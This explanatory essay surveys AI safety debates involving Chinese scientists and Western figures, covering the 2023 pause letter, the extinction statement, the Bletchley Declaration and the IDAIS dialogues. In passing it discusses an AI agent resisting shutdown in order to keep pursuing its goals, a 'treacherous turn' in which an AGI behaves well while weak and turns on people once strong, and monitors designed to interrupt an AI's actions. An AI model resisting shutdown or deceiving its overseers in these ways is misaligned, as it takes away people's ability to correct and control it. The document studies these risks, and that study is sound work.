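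Hinton told the audience that he knew of no case in which much less intelligent things controlled more intelligent ones. This is a reason to worry, but the comparison with AI is loose, since less intelligent animals such as gorillas did not design humans. Hinton made this point too. He said AI systems may lack the aggressive goals that evolution gave our ancestors because people build them, and developers might be able to give them ethical principles.

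Hinton's view here was close to that of LeCun, who thought that a machine would want only what its objectives made it want, but they disagreed about how much safety this provides. In a Shanghai speech in July 2025, reported in Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, Hinton said that AI agents would want to survive and gain more control because both would help them achieve the goals people had set. A system told to keep a factory running has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if no one gave it a survival instinct. LeCun could answer that designers should add a penalty for resisting shutdown, but that again raises Zhu's question of whether they can get the penalty right. Hinton seems to have the better case there, since LeCun's design had not been built.

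In TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, an interview from late 2025, Hinton suggested a partial answer, which was to give AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her child. Such an instinct is much like a hard-wired objective and would be just as hard to specify. He is still worried about the timing, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports his view that machines much smarter than people will arrive soon.

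### Cooperation under sanctions

Most of the press attention went to Altman. Bloomberg led with his call for China to help shape AI guardrails and noted that ChatGPT was not available there. *OpenAI CEO pushes for "global cooperation" with CCP on AI* (2023), a hostile article on the conservative American site Hot Air, presented the speech as an offer to share knowledge with the Chinese Communist Party. Altman's published remarks on cooperation were mainly about researchers, though international norms would have required talks with the Chinese government.

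Global Times reported the applause for Altman, his use of a Chinese proverb about a thousand-mile journey beginning with a single step, and Tegmark's praise of China's role. It presented American "decoupling" as an obstacle to cooperation. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told the newspaper that geopolitical tension could make international rules hard to agree. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Regulation Needs Global Commitment* (2023) repeated his doubts later that month, with a complaint that some Americans were hyping a threat from China.

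Since October 2022 the United States had restricted China's access to the advanced chips used to develop AI. Tech Wire Asia's *OpenAI reaches out to China for AI safety guidelines* noted that the conference's speakers came from companies including Huawei and iFlytek, both under American sanctions. The chip controls were also in tension with Altman's request, because some alignment research needs access to very capable models and the controls were meant to make such models harder for China to build.

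Altman's emphasis soon changed. In July 2024 he called for "democratic AI" to prevail over "authoritarian AI" (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*). In May 2025 he testified at a Senate hearing that Fortune (2025) described as being about winning the global AI race. He had told the Beijing audience that OpenAI would open-source more models to help with safety. When OpenAI released an open-weight model in 2025, he said that competition from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek had influenced the decision, according to The Standard's *Altman warns US may be underestimating Chinas AI surge*.

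Governments have not adopted the uniform guardrails he asked for. In July 2026, PBS reported that 29 countries had signed an agreement with China to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. One analyst saw this as a response to an American-led technology partnership. Experts have still kept in contact. Three American researchers travelled to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to discuss loss of control, and wrote in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* that they had found a basis for structured dialogue between the two countries.

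## What did Huang Tiejun say about risk, and which Chinese scientists signed the statements of 2023?

When Huang Tiejun spoke at the June forum, he had been writing for eight years about machines that surpass people. He was mostly hopeful at first and later became more worried, without giving up hope.

### From the "superbrain" to the dangers of AGI

In 2015 Huang published an essay on the "superbrain", a machine that could match or surpass the human brain. He saw no fundamental barrier to building one by copying the brain, either in hardware or in simulation, and thought that people would know by 2025 whether machines could overtake them. He argued that electronic parts were better than biological ones and that machines could work without rest, cooperate in any number and improve themselves. Hinton gave similar reasons for alarm in 2023, but Huang hoped that a superbrain would be less "psychologically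 narrow-minded" than people. According to Logogram, he acknowledged that he might be too optimistic and that nobody yet knew whether to expect "angels or devils".

The 2021 paper on AGI is much darker. Liu and colleagues, a team of seven that included Huang and the computer scientist Gao Wen, wrote it for a Chinese Academy of Engineering project on AI strategy. They traced the danger to three sources. The first is that people can't interpret the models. If a machine diagnoses patients, doctors can count how often it is right, but they can't tell which facts it relied on. The second is unreliable algorithms and hardware, as when a European rocket failed because a number was too large for its computer to store. The third, which the paper calls the "uncontrollability of consciousness", is that an AGI able to redesign itself could soon become impossible for humans to understand and stop taking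 orders.

The paper also explains that an AGI could behave well while it is weak and turn on people once it is strong, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "treacherous turn". Good behaviour in early tests may therefore reveal little about later behaviour. This is a serious problem for any method that judges a system by its answers, as FlagEval does, though it matters little for models too weak to plan such a turn.

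For the research stage, the team proposed work on interpretability, common technical standards, and a split between two networks. A value network would guide an action network. Engineers can't easily inspect the value network, so they would put explicit rules on the action network instead, and a separate monitor would watch the sequence of actions and interrupt it if it went wrong. Once AGI was in use, people would also have to rely on its motives. The paper takes four options from Bostrom:

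- writing the goals or rules down directly
- limiting the system's ambitions
- starting from an agent with acceptable motives and making it more intelligent
- specifying a process by which the system works out the right standards for itself

Liu and colleagues saw a problem with the first option, because a machine told to make people smile could stimulate their facial muscles instead of making them happy.

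The countermeasures are less convincing than the diagnosis. The team called evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to give a machine human values, but then said that reproducing the evolution of human values would be extremely difficult. Logogram also points out that "consciousness" sometimes means a useful ability to learn and sometimes a dangerous ability to escape control. The conclusion asks for an AGI that serves people passively and doesn't learn on its own initiative, though an earlier section recommends building AGI to pick up new knowledge automatically.

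Still, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, the paper stated clearly that an intelligence explosion would end in catastrophe by default, and that Chinese universities and companies were paying too little attention to safety.

### What Huang said in 2023 and afterwards

In his June forum talk on controlling machines more intelligent than people, Huang argued that people know too little about building safe AI to end the discussion, according to Concordia AI's summary.

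He sounded calmer in Science and Technology Daily later that month. He said controlling AI was a big challenge, "but that doesn't mean people can't manage AI". He reasoned that people are also "unpredictable intelligent systems", and that ethics and law have worked on them.

This comparison works for systems less capable than the institutions that supervise them. A court can punish a fraudster because the police, the banks and the judge are together more capable than he is. The comparison fails for a machine that outwits all of them, the case Huang had raised at the forum. His two statements are consistent only if the calmer one is about the AI of the near future.

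Huang later distinguished sudden dangers from slow ones. An atomic explosion alarms everyone at once, but the pollution from chemical fertilisers builds up for years before people notice. He counted the flood of low-quality AI text among the slow dangers. In 2024 he predicted that within 20 years AI would be able to do anything people can, orders of magnitude faster, and asked what would be left for people to do. He also wanted as much investment in responding to the risks as in development, but doubted this would happen.

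In a mid-2025 interview, Huang rejected slowing AI down. He said people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp. The image plays on the Chinese word for "contradiction", which combines the words for spear and shield.

That is hard to reconcile with the pause Huang had reportedly supported in 2023, because his general rule against blunting the spear leaves no room for one. He could say that six months without a sharper spear gives people time to build the shield, but that would make the two positions consistent only for a while. The image also suits misuse better than loss of control. If criminals use AI to break into banks, the banks can use AI to defend themselves. But if people can't control the AI itself, the defence has to be ready before the system is, which is the main argument for slowing down.

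Huang doesn't seem to have regretted the pause letter. In the same interview, he credited it with delaying GPT-5. Logogram reasonably finds this implausible, since OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime.

### Who signed the pause letter?

The letter of March 2023 asked for less than its reputation suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause covered only training runs for models beyond GPT-4, which very few developers could attempt, and not the use of existing systems or AI research in general. The institute suggested that a limit on computing power could define the runs to be paused, and it hoped companies would use the six months to agree on how to proceed more safely.

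The list of names was unreliable at first. The letter spread on social media before the institute was ready to publish it, and some people maliciously added the names of others who had not signed. The institute then tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list. A Chinese name on an early copy is therefore weak evidence that the person signed, unless that person confirmed it.

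Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who had led BAAI's ethics and safety centre, signed the statement calling for a six-month pause. He told the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* that companies were rushing into large models while few of them said how they would prevent the risks (Shen, 2023). He thought a pause was necessary but that six months would not be enough. He also considered the threat from AI as important as climate change, and possibly more urgent.

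The evidence that Huang signed is weaker than it is for Zeng, who confirmed his signature publicly. Logogram lists Huang as a signatory, and his praise of the letter in 2025 makes this believable but does not confirm it. If he did sign, he asked others to stop training larger language models when his own laboratory was about to release new ones. The two did not directly conflict, because Aquila was far smaller than any model the letter covered.

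### What did other people in China think of a pause?

Zeng and his colleagues ran a survey within a week of the letter's publication. *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023), from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, reports anonymous online answers collected by 4 April from 566 people across most Chinese provinces.

| Position on a six-month pause | Share |
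|---|---|
| Pause systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 27.39% |
| Pause all research on large models | 5.65% |
| Do not pause | 30.57% |
| A pause would have no effect | 29.51% |

About a third wanted some kind of pause, then, and the rest mostly opposed one or thought it pointless. (The published figures leave about 7% unexplained.)

People who worked on large models were the most opposed to the pause, at 45.71%. The survey report also gives this number as the share of opponents who worked on such models, but that doesn't fit the totals. The percentages for this group match a sample of 70 people, 32 of whom opposed the pause, which is a small sample for judging a whole industry.

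Opponents and doubters said that large models would do more good than harm, that China should develop and regulate them at the same time, and that nobody could really make developers stop. One called the appeal "just a show". Others thought the models were overrated and saw nothing to fear in them. The companies that employed many of these critics probably had similar objections. Supporters worried about opaque systems, misuse, unemployment and, in some cases, the end of humanity.

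Agreement was much broader on regulation. A mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance for every large model used in public-facing services had the support of 90.81% of respondents, including 82.66% of those who opposed a pause. But the question listed no drawbacks, and "framework" was vague enough that a respondent who wanted a short code of conduct and one who wanted licences for training runs could both have said yes.

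The sample was also unusual, in that about 92% already knew of large AI models and 86% expected them to be good for society. Zeng's team did not explain how it had found the participants, so the results can't be taken to represent Chinese opinion as a whole. Still, most respondents did not support the pause Zeng had endorsed, which is evidence against the idea that he used the survey to promote his own position.

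### The extinction statement and the two October documents

The extinction statement of May 2023 was less demanding than the pause letter. It called for reducing the risk of extinction to be a global priority but proposed no measures, so people on both sides of the pause debate could sign it. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) counted more than 370 signatories at launch. The three from China were Zeng and two Tsinghua researchers, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan, all of whom appear in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Zhang, a former president of Baidu, headed Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

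A longer copy of the Center for AI Safety's list also includes Alvin Wang Graylin, China president of the Taiwanese electronics company HTC. Counts of "Chinese signatories" therefore depend on the date of the list and whether they include executives who work in China for foreign companies. Of the three scientists on the list at launch, only Zeng had a known role at BAAI, and he signed as a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation.

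Zeng followed it up within days with *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023), in which he argued that countries should guard global safety together while they share the benefits. Global Times published the article on 4 June under a more urgent headline calling for global AI regulation "to ensure future human safety". In July he told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction. He said that people had given a superintelligence no practical reason to protect them, and that finding one might take decades. He doubted that current chatbots were truly intelligent, so his fear was mostly about later systems. He also asked that humans keep the final decision over nuclear weapons.

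Two more detailed documents came out in October. One came from the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell at Ditchley Park in Oxfordshire from 18 to 20 October. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* quotes the joint warning that without coordinated action, "uncontrolled frontier AI development" could pose unacceptable risks to humanity. The statement treats safety as a common good that deserves public and private money, and gives the leading AI countries a particular duty to restrain reckless competition.

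More than 20 experts attended, but only some signed. Tsinghua AIR, Zhang Ya-Qin's institute, names four Chinese signatories: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Zhang Hongjiang. Zhang Hongjiang's signature is the clearest link between BAAI and any of the year's statements, because he had been BAAI's founding chairman and signed as its adviser.

The other document was a paper, "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", which Bengio, Hinton, Yao and 21 others published in the same month. It asked large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Gao Qiqi, a political scientist in Shanghai, also co-wrote it, but Huang did not. The paper is more demanding than the extinction statement because anyone can compare the one-third figure with a laboratory's budget.

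### China signs at Bletchley

None of these signatures committed the Chinese government to anything. The government itself signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The declaration acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberate or accidental, and promised cooperation but set no binding limits.

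The Chinese government had already said something similar. At the Security Council meeting in July, Ambassador Zhang Jun asked that humanity keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". He also accused an unnamed developed country of holding back other countries' technology, a familiar complaint about the United States.

Chinese coverage of the declaration mixed very different dangers. Global Times (2023) asked whether AI might betray people, then described an accident in a South Korean factory, where an industrial robot killed a worker because it could not tell him from a box of vegetables. The robot was a simple machine, and a better camera might have prevented the accident. A law professor told the newspaper that developers should aim for value alignment from the start, but she had discrimination, deception and misuse in mind. A reader could finish the article in favour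 of AI safety without having thought about superintelligence.

### How much does a signature show?

Some American observers doubt that China has a real debate about AI risk. Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank, told a congressional hearing in 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" in China. *The State of AI Safety in China*, by Concordia AI's Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse, describes safety work there as much more advanced than foreigners tend to think. Their organisation exists to promote this work, so they know it well and have a reason to present it favourably.

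Logogram argues that the warnings are not a trick to make foreigners slow down, because most of the ones it examined were in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, and nobody had promoted them abroad. This is a good argument about speeches, but it applies less well to the statements of 2023, which Western organisations wrote in English and publicised around the world.

Of the 2023 statements, the pause letter is the one that Chinese scientists would most plausibly have signed out of self-interest. No Chinese laboratory had a model beyond GPT-4, so a halt would have restricted China's competitors first. The Future of Life Institute responded to this worry by saying that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. If Chinese scientists had seen the letter as an easy way to slow the Americans, many more of them would probably have signed it.

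A more plausible motive is the wish for standing abroad. Logogram suspects that some experts, most likely those who came to the subject recently and say little of substance, talk about safety to join a global class of farsighted scientists. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, fits this description better than Huang or Zeng does. In May 2023 he called on countries to prevent humans from losing control of AI, and Concordia AI believed he was the first head of a major Chinese technology company to do so in public. But his speech was mostly about the benefits of large models, and he said that China needed a seat at the "cards table" to have any influence over the rules. He may have been worried as well, but one passage in a speech is little evidence to judge by.

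Huang raised the possibility of "devils" eight years before such warnings became popular, and he published his 2021 paper when the subject attracted little attention. Zeng kept repeating his warning. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development*, an interview with a People's Daily commentator, he said that a superintelligence might have thoughts people could not understand, which would make it harder to control. These long records are much better evidence of sincerity than the signatures are. They don't show how much either man would give up for safety, and Huang's preference for shields over slower progress suggests that he, at least, had limits.

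Scientists can be sincere and still want to influence policy. The 2021 paper was part of a project meant to advise on strategy, and Zeng sat on the science ministry's expert committee for AI governance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that when leading Chinese figures attended Bletchley and signed the extinction statement, they helped make AI safety a legitimate policy priority, though one ranked below economic growth. A foreign statement could therefore help a scientist at home by showing officials that respected people elsewhere took the same risk seriously.

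DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* considers whether the wording of Xi's July 2026 speech shows a growing fear of unpredictable machines. A Party journal had just used "human control" in a broader sense that included protecting human judgement and power, and possible limits on access to Chinese open models could reflect a wish to keep control of the technology. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is more hopeful and cites scholars such as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who called for cooperation with the United States on existential risks. Both readings can be right if scholars and officials use the same words for different purposes.

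### From Beijing in 2024 to a national association

The dialogue that began at Ditchley Park moved to Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* records that this second meeting recommended red lines, or things no AI system should do, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. That red line was more precise than anything in the 2023 statements, and a laboratory could test for it.

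BAAI's people became more visible in the series. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists among the signatories Huang, as BAAI's chairman, and Tang Jie, who had led BAAI's work on language models and was by then chief scientist at Zhipu AI. Tang signed at the third meeting, in Venice in 2024. Two more meetings followed, in Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

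Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association around the Paris summit of February 2025, as a counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. BAAI joined as an institution, whereas in 2023 only individuals connected with it had signed warnings about AI.
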